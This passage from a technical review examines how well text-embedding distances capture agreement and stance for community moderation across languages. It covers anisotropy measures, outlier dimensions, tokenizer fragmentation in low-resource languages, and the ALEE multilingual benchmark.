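so that a statement scores higher the nearer it lies to the writer's own position in the reduced space. These projected embeddings reach 77.6% on natural triplets and 81.1% on hard ones, without any hard triplets in their training. The information about stance was evidently in the original embeddings all along, but cosine buried it under everything else. In the legal/illegal example, the projection gives the agreeing statement a similarity of 0.99 and the reversed one −0.74, whereas tuning separates them only narrowly, at 0.81 and 0.79. Fitting the projection on top of the tuned encoder raises hard accuracy to 87.4% and hardly changes natural accuracy.

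With about 50 labelled comparisons per topic, the projection matches the tuned encoder on natural triplets. Many small communities could collect that number for one topic, but a forum covers many topics. The benefit also varies by subject. In one abortion survey, the projection raised the rank correlation between closeness and participants' ratings from 0.42 to 0.72. In a survey about how chatbots should personalise their answers, it raised the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.33. The chatbot survey is closer to what a community model has to get right than the abortion survey, which covers a dispute with two well-known sides.

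Triplets test only how statements rank for one participant at a time, but acceptance density adds up distances to posts by many people. It therefore requires a given distance to represent roughly the same amount of agreement for each person. Even a good result on triplets would not show this, and Blair and colleagues did not establish it.

### Language as a component of wording

The same decomposition suggests a problem for communities that use more than one language or dialect. This is an inference from the English results, not something that Blair and colleagues tested. The language of a post is part of its wording, so it belongs in Δ_T. If it has directions of its own, the margin becomes

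Δ_S + Δ_L + Δ_W

where Δ_L comes from the language or dialect and Δ_W from the remaining differences in wording. Suppose the anchor is in English, a reply that agrees with it is in Hausa, and a reply that disagrees is in English. If stance contributes +0.10, language −0.15 and other wording nothing, the opposing English reply wins.

Language can be a large component of a text's embedding. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) compared Portuguese, Spanish and French versions of the same sentences from the European Parliament and found that they grouped by language more than by content in every layer. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) found strong grouping by language in multilingual-e5-large, an encoder built for search, though its evidence is a two-dimensional plot, which can distort distances. Neither study measured stance, so how often language outweighs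 stance remains open.

As with vocabulary, a correlation could hide the error. On a forum about regional independence, supporters might mostly write in the regional language and opponents in the national one. An encoder that only separated the two languages would then predict votes well. It would fail for supporters who write in the national language, but a test on ordinary posts would include too few of them to reveal the failure.

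Unlike other aspects of wording, the language of a reply may matter to members for its own sake. On a forum that exists to keep a language in use, members may reject a sensible reply because it is in English. Some of Δ_L is then part of their preference, and a correction that removed all of Δ_L would remove that part too.

### K-pop fans and Black Lives Matter

Kim and Introne (2025), in *Belief Alignment vs Opinion Leadership*, had to compare beliefs across two languages. They asked why fans of Korean pop music joined the Black Lives Matter movement after police murdered George Floyd in May 2020. Fans might already have shared the movement's beliefs, or they might have followed the lead of the group BTS, which declared its support ten days later. The study used about 29 million tweets by 2,948 users who wrote in Korean, English or both.

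Kim and Introne translated the Korean tweets into English before embedding anything, because their tool for extracting beliefs parses only English. Translation removes most of Δ_L, but any translation errors remain in the text that the encoder compares. Kim and Introne acknowledge this loss in translation, which would be greater for a language with weaker translation models than Korean has.

They then tested nine encoders on pairs drawn from six probe sentences. Two pairs express opposed beliefs: that America has never fully addressed its oppression of Black people versus that it has no discrimination, and that Floyd died of heart disease versus police brutality. Another pair joins the police brutality sentence to unrelated praise for BTS (also known as Bangtan), and the last consists of two sentences praising the group. The cosines were:

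| Encoder | Opposed: discrimination | Opposed: Floyd's death | Unrelated | Both praise BTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa, trained on inference | 0.05 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.45 |
| m2-bert | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| LaBSE | 0.51 | 0.85 | −0.09 | 0.32 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
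| Instructor-XL | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| GTE-large | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

Seven of the nine encoders place the contradictory accounts of Floyd's death closer together than the two compliments, and GTE-large ties them. Only the XLM-RoBERTa model, which Kim and Introne chose, clearly separates agreement from contradiction. Its developers had trained it on natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Such training may not help as much elsewhere. In Blair and colleagues' comparison, a similar English model scored 59.9% on natural triplets, about two points above all-mpnet-base-v2. Four pairs are also a very small test. All the probes were in English, so they don't show how any of these encoders would have placed the original Korean.

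With the chosen encoder, Kim and Introne sorted the tweets into 266 clusters of beliefs. They found moderate support for shared beliefs as the cause, since fans' activity around race and police brutality rose before BTS spoke. To check the clusters, they had a language model compare 5,294 pairs of tweets, each pair taken from a single cluster and from users with similar overall patterns of belief. The model labeled 71% of the pairs aligned, 16% impossible to compare and 13% opposed. Its labels agreed well with those of human coders on a sample of 99 pairs, though some are debatable. In one pair labeled opposed, for example, a tweet may simply be reporting that Donald Trump had congratulated his attorney general.

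An error of that size is tolerable when describing what two communities talk about. It is more serious for acceptance density because the formula has no negative terms, so a nearby post that contradicts a candidate raises its score as much as one that supports it.

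## Anisotropy: vectors crowded into few directions

In Kim and Introne's comparison of four sentence pairs, e5-large-v2 gave the unrelated pair a cosine similarity of 0.73 and all-mpnet-base-v2 gave it 0.02, but both encoders ranked it the least similar. The 0.73 is high because e5-large-v2 maps almost all texts to vectors that point in similar directions.

This is one form of anisotropy, the uneven use of an embedding space. Researchers also use the word when embeddings vary mainly along a few directions. The two conditions often occur together, but they affect acceptance density differently.

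### Average cosine and IsoScore

The simpler measure is the average cosine between random texts. Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, compute it over n random pairs of sentences with embeddings x and y:

A = (1/n) Σ cos(x, y)

An average near 1 means that all the vectors lie in a narrow cone. Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, object that this does not measure isotropy at all, because isotropy in the mathematical sense means equal variance in every direction. Their own score starts by rotating the axes until the coordinates are uncorrelated. It then takes the variances v₁, …, v_d along the d new axes, scales that list to length √d, and measures how far it lies from a list of d ones:

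δ = ‖ √d · v/‖v‖ − (1, …, 1) ‖ / √(2(d − √d))

IsoScore = [ (d − δ²(d − √d))² − d ] / [ d(d − 1) ]

The formula looks forbidding, but it multiplies out to something short:

k = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ²  and  IsoScore = (k − 1)/(d − 1)

Here k is the effective number of dimensions in use. In a two-dimensional space with variances of 3 and 1, k is 16/10 = 1.6 and the IsoScore is 0.6. With variances of 75 and 1, k falls to 1.03 and the IsoScore to 0.03.

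Adding the same vector to every embedding leaves the IsoScore unchanged, because IsoScore depends on variance around the mean, and the mean shifts with the points. The average cosine changes, and approaches 1 if the added vector is long enough. Conversely, points spaced evenly along a line on both sides of the origin have an average cosine of about 0 although they use a single dimension, because their cosines are 1 and −1 in equal numbers.

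Real encoders show the same separation. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 of them on short, mostly English texts. Some had contrastive training, while others, such as GPT-2, Mistral-7B and multilingual BERT, are plain language models whose internal vectors serve as embeddings:

| Encoder | Average cosine | IsoScore | Variance in the largest coordinate (%) |
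|---|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.222 | 0.3 |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 0.124 | 0.2 |
| multilingual-E5-large | 0.707 | 0.116 | 0.2 |
| multilingual BERT | 0.445 | 0.068 | 0.5 |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 0.008 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.004 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 41.1 |

BGE-large and multilingual-E5-large spread variance across their dimensions about equally well, but their average cosine similarities are 0.31 and 0.71, respectively. Mistral-7B has a lower average cosine similarity than multilingual-E5-large but uses a far smaller share of its dimensions.

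### A component that every text shares

Suppose each embedding consists of a content vector of length one plus a shared vector, identical for all texts, that has a squared length of 3 and stands at right angles to the content. If the content vectors of two texts have cosine c, the whole embeddings have an inner product of 3 + c. Each has length √(3 + 1) = 2, so their cosine is

(3 + c)/4

With the shared component, content cosines of 0.2 and 0.6 become 0.80 and 0.90. All pairs keep their relative order, but a fixed threshold no longer has the same meaning. A developer who counts any cosine above 0.85 as a match would have rejected both pairs without the shared component. With it, the developer accepts any pair with a content cosine above 0.4, including the one at 0.6.

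This problem mostly does not affect acceptance density. The choice of the 150 nearest contexts depends only on the order of their distances. Once the embeddings are scaled to length one, the shared component halves every distance. The bandwidth σ scales with the median distance, so it halves too, and the scores do not change.

A developer who fixes σ by hand loses this protection. In the earlier example, one candidate has cosines of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 to three accepted replies, and the near-copy has 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. With σ = 0.5, the near-copy scores 0.25 and the other candidate 0.21. If the developer keeps σ at 0.5 but moves to an encoder that adds the shared component to the same content vectors, the near-copy scores 0.60 and the other candidate 0.67, which flips the preference pair.

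Gerard and Volkova's results fit this account. Accuracy on Reddit did not fall when they switched from all-mpnet-base-v2, whose average cosine similarity is close to 0, to E5-large-v2, from a family whose averages are around 0.7.

The component cancels only if it is the same for every text and the content vectors have similar lengths. A component that differs by language, as in a forum that mixes two languages, does not cancel.

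### A few dominant directions

A direction with high variance is more troublesome because its value differs from text to text. Let each embedding again contain a content vector of length one, plus a single extra coordinate that has nothing to do with content. The anchor's extra coordinate is 2. Reply A has a content cosine of 0.6 with the anchor and an extra coordinate of 0.5, and reply B has a content cosine of 0.2 and an extra coordinate of 2. The full cosines are

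A: (0.6 + 2 × 0.5)/(√5 × √1.25) = 0.64

B: (0.2 + 2 × 2)/(√5 × √5) = 0.84

Reply B wins although its content is much farther away. No threshold or bandwidth can repair this, since the order itself is wrong.

Such a coordinate might encode word frequency. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) found that in multilingual BERT, an early network trained on 104 languages, words of similar frequency gathered in the same regions in English, Spanish and Arabic.

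Parupudi tested how much dominant directions matter. He scored sentence pairs with cosine and 18 other measures that need no fitting, and compared the scores with labels for similarity, paraphrase and inference. In nine of the 19 encoders, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. On these, cosine's rank correlation with the labels was only 0.324, and the best alternative beat it by an average of 0.055. On the other ten, the advantage was 0.001.

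The successful alternatives to cosine compare the rank order of the coordinates or add up absolute differences, so one huge coordinate cannot dominate the rest. The Gaussian kernel, which acceptance density uses, does not limit the effect of a huge coordinate this way, and it scored 0.006 below cosine on the encoders with crowded vectors.

The alternatives' advantage over cosine had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share of the variance, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine. By the first measure, cosine is safe to use with Multilingual-E5-large, even though the model's average cosine is 0.71. Parupudi also removed the ten leading directions from each crowded encoder. This nearly erased the alternatives' advantage, so those directions were probably its cause.

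The results are reassuring for anyone using a well-trained English encoder. They are less reassuring for developers whose language has no such encoder and who use the internal vectors of a general language model instead, since most of the crowded encoders are models of that kind. Switching from cosine to a better measure would recover only part of the loss, because cosine averaged 0.602 on the well-spread encoders, far above what any alternative achieved on the crowded ones. Parupudi did not test matching across languages, and few of the encoders were multilingual.

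### Outlier dimensions in multilingual BERT and XLM-R

In early work on multilingual models, researchers looked for outlier dimensions, which are single coordinates with unusually large values in almost every text. A coordinate usually counts as an outlier if its average lies more than three standard deviations from the mean of all coordinates. Like the shared component above, a coordinate that is large and nearly constant raises the average cosine.

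Rajaee and Pilehvar examined multilingual BERT on Wikipedia text in English, Spanish, Arabic, Turkish, Sundanese and Swahili. The average cosine similarity between random words ranged from 0.24 to 0.27. No single coordinate contributed more than about 4% of that average, whereas the largest coordinate in the English-only version of BERT contributed 39%. They concluded that the multilingual space was highly anisotropic but had no outlier dimensions.

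Hämmerl and colleagues did find outliers in multilingual BERT. Their version of the model distinguishes capital letters, unlike Rajaee and Pilehvar's, and they averaged the word vectors into sentence vectors. They acknowledge that averaging reduces the spread, so more coordinates count as outliers under the three-deviation rule.

The choice of layer probably matters as much. In the eighth of the model's 12 layers, Hämmerl and colleagues found one clearly dominant coordinate, which contributed 0.39 of an average cosine of 0.73. In the final layer, the only one that Rajaee and Pilehvar analysed, the largest outlier contributed 0.03 of 0.61. On that layer, the two papers differ mainly in how they define an outlier.

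Hämmerl and colleagues then set outlier coordinates to zero to see whether search across languages improved. In XLM-R, the model they used, coordinate 588 alone contributed 0.77 of the average cosine of 0.92. Zeroing it raised accuracy from 50.4% to 53.0% on Tatoeba, which tests whether a model can find the English translations of sentences in 36 other languages. The gain is small even though the coordinate contributed more than four fifths of the average cosine, roughly as one would expect if it mostly shifts all texts in the same direction.

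Zeroing 18 large coordinates raised accuracy to 60.1%. BUCC tests how well a model finds translated pairs in large collections where most sentences have no translation. Removing coordinate 588 raised the combined score for precision and recall on BUCC from 59.1 to 59.6, and removing all 18 raised it to 64.4. Removing a different outlier alone lowered it to 58.0.

Hämmerl and colleagues chose the 18 coordinates by looking at the test languages, which they concede a working system could not do. Even so, a sentence encoder made by training XLM-R further on translations scored 85.2% on Tatoeba with no coordinates removed. Outliers therefore explain only a modest part of XLM-R's failures.

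Rajaee and Pilehvar compared cosine similarities with human similarity ratings but did not test search. They found that removing dominant directions within clusters of vectors raised the rank correlation for Spanish–English pairs from 0.31 to 0.46.

### Thirty languages in nine language models

If a model has seen little text in a language, its vectors for that language may be more crowded. Meyer and Buys (2026), in *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, tested this with 30 languages and nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which have between 1 and 12 billion parameters. The developers of these models do not disclose their training data, so Meyer and Buys estimated each language's data size from MADLAD-400, a public collection of web text. They sorted the languages into five tiers:

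| Tier | Characters of web text | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | more than 200 billion | English, Spanish, Dutch |
| High | more than 5 billion | Turkish, Danish, Latvian |
| Medium | 500 million to 5 billion | Hausa, Kiswahili, Amharic |
| Low | 100 to 500 million | Yorùbá, isiZulu, Igbo |
| Very low | less than 100 million | Wolof, Ewe, Oromo |

For each language, they passed translated sentences from the FLORES collection through every model. In each layer, they computed the average cosine of 1,000 random pairs of tokens (the subword pieces that the model processes) and the IsoScore of 5,000 tokens. The rank correlations with data size in the final layer were:

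| Model | Average cosine | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.90 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.95 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | −0.73 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.74 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.58 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.40 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.25 | 0.25 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the less data a language has, the higher its average cosine and the lower its IsoScore, with few exceptions. The relationship is weaker in Qwen and weakest in Gemma, the family with the best multilingual abilities. Meyer and Buys emphasise that each correlation has the same sign in all nine models, but with 30 languages a correlation of 0.25 is not distinguishable from zero. The signs are consistent only in the final layer. A quarter of the way through Gemma 3 4B, the correlation for cosine is +0.80, which means that languages with more data are more crowded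 there.

The rank correlation is strong, but the scores differ little in absolute terms. Final-layer IsoScores in Llama 3.1 8B run from roughly 0.005 to 0.02, which corresponds to about 20 to 80 effective dimensions out of 4,096. English uses more of the space than Wolof, but both use only a tiny part of it.

Amharic's values deviate from what its data size would predict, and its profile across the layers looks unlike those of other languages in its tier. Meyer and Buys attribute this to its script, Ge'ez, because the other 29 languages all use the Latin alphabet and Amharic shares no subwords with them. The trend holds among the Latin-script languages alone, but for communities that write in another script, the study's only example is Amharic, which does not follow the trend.

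Tokenization could also account for part of the trend. If the tokenizer splits a language into very short pieces, the same pieces recur often, so two random tokens are more likely to be identical or nearly identical.

Meyer and Buys next asked whether reducing the crowding would make the models better. They continued the training of all nine models separately on text in ten African languages, with between 49 million characters (Oromo) and 858 million (Hausa) per language. In some runs they added one of two penalties to the ordinary training loss L. CosReg penalises a high average cosine among the M final-layer token vectors h in a batch:

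L + (1/M²) Σ cos(hᵢ, hⱼ), summed over i ≠ j

The other penalty, I-STAR, comes from Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, and penalises a low IsoScore:

L + (1 − IsoScore*)

where IsoScore* is a version of the score that stays reliable on small samples and that training can optimise.

Both penalties changed the geometry as intended. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary continued training lowered the average cosine by 0.02 and CosReg lowered it by 0.20, while the IsoScore hardly changed. I-STAR raised the IsoScore by 0.027 and hardly changed the average cosine. A developer can therefore change either property almost independently of the other.

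Meyer and Buys found that CosReg had a marginal effect on performance on IrokoBench, a set of human-translated tests of inference, knowledge and mathematics in African languages. Compared with ordinary continued training, CosReg raised the overall average by 0.4 percentage points for Gemma 3 4B and by 0.1 for three other models with at least 4 billion parameters, but lowered it by 0.1 for Qwen3 4B. For the four smaller models, the change was between −0.2 and +0.1.

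The largest improvements came in mathematics, where Gemma 3 12B rose from 15.6% to 16.5% without worked examples in the prompt. I-STAR did no better than ordinary training overall. Meyer and Buys describe the benefit of CosReg as marginal and limited to the larger models, and most of these differences are small enough to be noise.

They also suggest that CosReg did better than I-STAR because separating tokens from their neighbours matters more than using the whole space evenly. That explanation is doubtful, because moving all vectors by the same amount changes the average cosine of random tokens but not the distances between them, so the average cosine is not a local measure. Rudman and Eickhoff had already found that CosReg works mainly by shifting the mean.

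All of these measurements concern token vectors inside language models, whose final layer is used to predict the next token. A sentence encoder pools such vectors and is usually trained further, which can greatly change the geometry. In a small comparison on Wikipedia sentences, Hämmerl and colleagues found that the average cosine in XLM-R was above 0.99 in all six languages. In the sentence encoder derived from XLM-R, it was 0.17 for English and Turkish, 0.19 for Spanish, 0.21 for Arabic, 0.28 for Sundanese and 0.59 for Swahili.

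The extra training removed most of the crowding, but not equally across languages. Data size alone does not explain the differences, because XLM-R's training data contained even less Sundanese than Swahili. Hämmerl and colleagues suspect poor Swahili data or tokenization. A forum that used this encoder to flag posts as near-duplicates at a cosine similarity of 0.6 would flag a large share of unrelated Swahili pairs but few unrelated English ones.

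Covering many languages may itself add some crowding to a model's vectors. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) centred the token vectors of each sentence, which removes any shared component, and found that they were still slightly closer together in multilingual models than in monolingual ones. The average cosine distance between them was 0.02 lower, and the gap widened in later layers.

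### Whether anisotropy does harm

Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is a defect, partly because they test different uses of the vectors. Parupudi, Hämmerl and colleagues, and Rajaee and Pilehvar all compare fixed vectors directly and find that dominant directions or outliers can hurt results. Researchers who don't consider anisotropy a defect usually train something on top of the vectors.

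Rudman and Eickhoff fine-tuned three English models on nine tasks, such as judging sentiment and answering questions. They reversed the I-STAR penalty so that it rewarded variance concentrated in few directions. These models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of the 27 combinations of model and task, mostly by less than a point. Some of these gains may come from tuning the penalty's strength for each combination, but greater anisotropy did not generally harm performance.

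Anisotropy should do little harm to a trained classifier, because the classifier learns its own weight for each direction and can ignore one that is large but useless. Rudman and Eickhoff also cite a proof by Mickus and colleagues that perfectly even variance is incompatible with the tight clusters a classifier needs to separate its categories. Meyer and Buys also tried the reversed penalty and found that it did not help in continued training, so its advantage may be specific to fine-tuning.

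In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) fine-tuned 21 language models on English tasks and tested them in up to nine other languages. The two families that transferred best, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic. Their randomly chosen vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, and in the layer where languages mixed most, two directions accounted for 98% of the variance.

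The same study shows that anisotropy can make measurements of an embedding space misleading. One existing measure of how much languages share keeps only the directions with the most variance, then counts how often a token's vector fits another language better than its own. Both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, a mainly English one, scored 0.03, although their average accuracies in other languages were 0.55 and 0.41, respectively. Where scores were high, the directions the measure kept contained almost no information about language. A classifier using only the discarded directions could still identify the language 96 to 99% of the time.

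A measure based on finding neighbours from other languages in the full space did much better, achieving a rank correlation of 0.90 with transfer. Holmström and colleagues studied ten well-resourced languages and no sentence encoders, and they note that the ranking of measures might differ for languages with little training data.

Acceptance density is vulnerable to anisotropy because it compares fixed vectors with a fixed formula and has no learned weights to discount a useless direction. The projection that Blair and colleagues fit to people's votes can give such a direction a weight near zero, which may be part of why it did better than plain cosine.

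Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, approach the dispute from another side and ask where the crowding comes from. The average cosine distance between sentences settles at about 0.8 for all-mpnet, 0.6 for bge-large and 0.2 for e5-large, yet the three perform comparably in practice. Gao and colleagues argue that crowding hurts search only when it results from pooling text on different subjects. If a text's vector is the average of k sentence vectors of length one, with an average cosine distance of C between them, then its average cosine with its own sentences is

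√(1 − C(k − 1)/k)

If a text's vector is the average of equal-length sentence vectors at right angles to one another, its cosine similarity to each is 0.71 for two sentences and 0.32 for ten. With ten, the text's vector represents none of its sentences well. Real encoders do not simply average sentences, but Gao and colleagues found the predicted pattern in bge-large when they joined ten sentences at a time from scientific papers. The more varied the sentences, the farther the text's embedding lay from them, with a rank correlation of 0.88.

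Such averaging also makes the vectors of different texts more similar. If random sentences have an average cosine of 0.2, texts that each average ten random sentences have an average cosine of about 0.71. On a support forum, a long post that thanks earlier commenters, describes a bad week and asks about medication could therefore lie close to many other long posts that have little in common with it. Unlike a shared component, this crowding loses detail that rescaling the distances cannot restore.

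## How English-heavy training shapes the space

Languages with little training text tend to have more crowded vectors. English-heavy training also affects which words the tokenizer keeps whole, which texts the encoder learns to place together and, in some models, how the middle layers represent a sentence. Anyone trying to improve embedding distances for a low-resource language needs to know which of these effects matters most, because adding text, building a new vocabulary and collecting new training pairs differ widely in cost.

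### Shares of the training text

Few developers publish how much text in each language they used to train a model, so researchers often use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a stand-in. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) classifies a language as high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%. Ten of the paper's 23 languages are high-resource, including English, German and Japanese. Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba are low-resource.

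Every passage in pretraining adjusts the same shared weights, so a language with 0.1% of the passages accounts for about one adjustment in a thousand. Developers can compensate by drawing small languages more often. A common rule draws language i with a probability proportional to

qᵢ^(1/T)

where qᵢ is the language's share of the text and T, the temperature, evens out the shares as it rises. In a corpus split 99 to 1, T = 2 raises the smaller language from 1% of training to about 9%. This adds no new text, so the model meets the same passages nine times as often. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, cite earlier work that found negligible harm from repeating text up to four times. Nine repetitions would go well beyond that.

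A long list of supported languages can hide the imbalance. *KinyaEmbed* (2026) notes that Kinyarwanda, the national language of Rwanda, is barely represented in the popular multilingual encoders LaBSE, multilingual E5 and BGE-M3, even though LaBSE was trained on translation pairs in 109 languages.

### Words in pieces

Small languages also suffer from subword fragmentation, the splitting of their words into many small pieces. Take "The doctor believes the treatment works" and its translation into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh from Switzerland: "Il miedi crei che la terapia funcziuna". A vocabulary with few Sursilvan words might cut the pair like this (the cuts are illustrative, not the output of a particular tokenizer):

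| Language | Pieces | Count |
|---|---|---|
| English | The · doctor · believes · the · treatment · works | 6 |
| Sursilvan | Il · mi · edi · cre · i · che · la · terapia · func · zi · una | 11 |

The tokenizer keeps four of the Sursilvan words whole only because Italian has the same words. It splits the verb *funcziuna* ("works") into three pieces, one of which, *una*, is also Italian for "a". None of the pieces starts with a vector closely related to working, so the network has to build the verb's meaning in its layers.

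Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, traced how language models reassemble words that have been split into pieces. They copied the internal vector of a piece into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word, and checked which word it produced. When the name "Layla" was split into "L", "ay" and "la", the vector at "ay" produced "Lay" in the first layer, but the vector at "la" did not produce the whole name until the fifth. Models can therefore recover a split word, but it takes them several layers. They presumably do this best for words that appear often in their training data, so a rare language would be at a disadvantage both because its words are split more and because models are worse at reassembling them.

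Mehta and colleagues also counted pieces for the same texts in 111 languages, using the tokenizer of Qwen3, a Chinese family of language models. Odia, a major language of eastern India, needed about ten times as many pieces as English, and Hindi more than four times as many. The writing system predicted the count better than the amount of available text did. Vocabularies consist mostly of pieces in the Latin alphabet, and many tokenizers fall back on raw bytes for characters they lack. A Chinese character takes three bytes, compared with one for an unaccented Latin letter. Qwen3 officially supports Odia and Burmese, yet its tokenizer splits them into more pieces than Māori and Amharic, which it does not support.

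Fragmentation can also cut off the end of a post. Suppose an encoder reads at most 500 pieces, and a 400-word English post just fits. If the same post in Odia splits into ten times as many pieces, the encoder reads only the first tenth, and the vector represents little more than the opening sentences.

### Pairs that start in English

Developers often start from English data for contrastive training too. To train its search models, *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) machine-translated English queries and documents into French, German, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Swedish, Norwegian and Arabic, producing about 2.8 billion pairs. In a quarter of each language's pairs, the query and the document are in different languages.

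Data translated from English keeps the original's careful filtering, but also its subject matter. The Arabic pairs, for example, cover what people asked in English. None of the eight languages is short of digital text. Translated data may also contribute to English preference, a retriever's tendency to rank English texts above equally relevant ones in other languages.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data in the target language can greatly improve an encoder. In *Less is More* (2026), fine-tuning multilingual E5 on just 10,000 noisy synthetic pairs raised its score on a hand-curated Armenian search test from 58.2 to 79.4, above the scores of larger encoders. A dataset that small could not have taught the network Armenian, so most of the knowledge must already have been there in a form that the encoder's distances did not reflect.

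Kinyarwanda seems to be a harder case. *KinyaEmbed* reports that a network pretrained specifically on Kinyarwanda outperformed even a generic multilingual network with extra tuning for African languages at judging sentence similarity. The results probably differ because multilingual E5 was pretrained on far more Armenian than Kinyarwanda. Fine-tuning on pairs can rearrange what a network has learned about a language, but it is a poor substitute for pretraining on text in that language.

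### A test across 275 languages

*ALEE* (Any-Language Evaluation of Embeddings), published in July 2026, lets researchers compare these causes across many more languages. Developed at the University of Zurich, it alters an English sentence in one controlled way and checks whether an encoder still matches the foreign translation to the original.

The procedure parses the English sentence into a graph that records who does what to whom. It then makes one edit to the graph and generates a new sentence from the edited graph. The edit can add a negation, swap two roles, or replace a word with its opposite or a broader term, such as "bird" for "penguin". The procedure then uses a separate model, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, to discard new sentences whose meaning is too close to the original.

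In the Sursilvan example, the altered sentence is "The doctor doesn't believe the treatment works". The encoder passes if the Sursilvan sentence has a higher cosine similarity with the original sentence than with the altered one. Guessing would score 0.5. Nobody has to understand the Sursilvan, so the test works for any language with translations from or into English. The developers checked 200 altered sentences from each of three collections by hand and judged at least 99% of them valid.

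They tested 17 encoders, six of which appear here with their accuracy on each collection:

| Encoder | FLORES-200 (200 languages) | WMT24++ (61) | BOUQuET (275) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multilingual-E5-large-instruct | 0.905 | 0.899 | 0.842 | 0.882 |
| LaBSE | 0.896 | 0.917 | 0.823 | 0.879 |
| BGE-M3 | 0.887 | 0.885 | 0.782 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.842 | 0.839 | 0.723 | 0.801 |
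| gte-multilingual-base | 0.818 | 0.819 | 0.760 | 0.799 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.696 | 0.735 | 0.644 | 0.691 |

Size helps within the Qwen3 family, but the eight-billion-parameter version still scores below LaBSE, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. LaBSE has an advantage because it was trained to pick the right translation from among similar sentences, which is almost exactly this test. It placed contradictory statements close together in Kim and Introne's probe, but it can still do well on ALEE, where the right answer is a translation and only needs to score higher than the other options by any margin. Replies on a forum are hardly ever translations of one another, so this table is not a good reason to choose LaBSE for acceptance density.

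Text length also affects accuracy. On BOUQuET, accuracy fell by 16% from single sentences to paragraphs the length of many forum posts, even though the alteration still affected only one sentence.

### What the correlations can separate

Across languages, average accuracy on FLORES-200 tended to rise with the amount of text a language has in CC-100, the web corpus used to pretrain XLM-R (rank correlation 0.77). It tended to fall with the number of pieces into which XLM-R's tokenizer splits a typical sentence (correlation −0.79), a pattern that also holds among the written varieties of Romansh. The correlation with the number of pieces was weaker on the other two collections, at −0.71 for BOUQuET and −0.52 for WMT24++.

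*ALEE* compares pretraining with fine-tuning for gte-multilingual-base, whose developers published the amounts of data used at each stage. On FLORES-200, the rank correlation was 0.68 with the number of fine-tuning pairs in a language and 0.55 with the amount of pretraining text. The gap was widest on WMT24++, where the correlations were 0.64 and 0.34.

A language with plenty of web text usually also gets more of the vocabulary and more fine-tuning pairs, so each correlation partly reflects the others. The correlations alone therefore don't establish that fine-tuning pairs matter more, though the Armenian result also points that way. If the amounts of pretraining and fine-tuning data correlate at 0.8, the correlation between pretraining text and accuracy among languages with equal fine-tuning data would be about 0.02. If the two amounts correlate at 0.5, it would be 0.34. The published figures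 are thus consistent with pretraining having almost no separate influence or a substantial one, and they come from a single encoder.

The effect of fragmentation is also hard to isolate. A high token count can result from a tokenizer vocabulary that covers the language poorly, from the writing system, or from a grammar that builds long words. Grammar may also affect the embeddings directly, since *Investigating the Structural Properties of Linguistic Biases in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that four models gave more similar vectors to languages with more similar syntax.

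A more basic limitation, which the ALEE paper acknowledges, is that ALEE uses English as the reference. A low score shows that a language matches English poorly, but the distances within that language might still be good, and those distances matter most to a community that writes only in that language. A high score shows only that the encoder preserves distinctions that English makes. French speakers can say "you are wrong" as *tu as tort* to a friend or *vous avez tort* to a stranger. No edit to the English sentence can produce that difference, which on some forums could decide whether members accept a reply.

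### Changing only the vocabulary

Von Rad and colleagues tested fragmentation directly by training 39 language models of one billion parameters each and changing only the tokenizer. Each model was trained on English, German, French, Arabic or Chinese alone, or on English plus one of the others. Every vocabulary had 64,000 entries, but the tokenizers were trained on text from 419, 20, five or two languages. The 419-language version samples its languages almost evenly, so it splits words because many languages share the vocabulary, not because English takes up most of it.

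To measure cross-lingual alignment, they used a score from Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2024), in *MEXA*. Take n sentences and their English translations, and let cᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity between foreign sentence i and English sentence j. The score is the share of sentences for which

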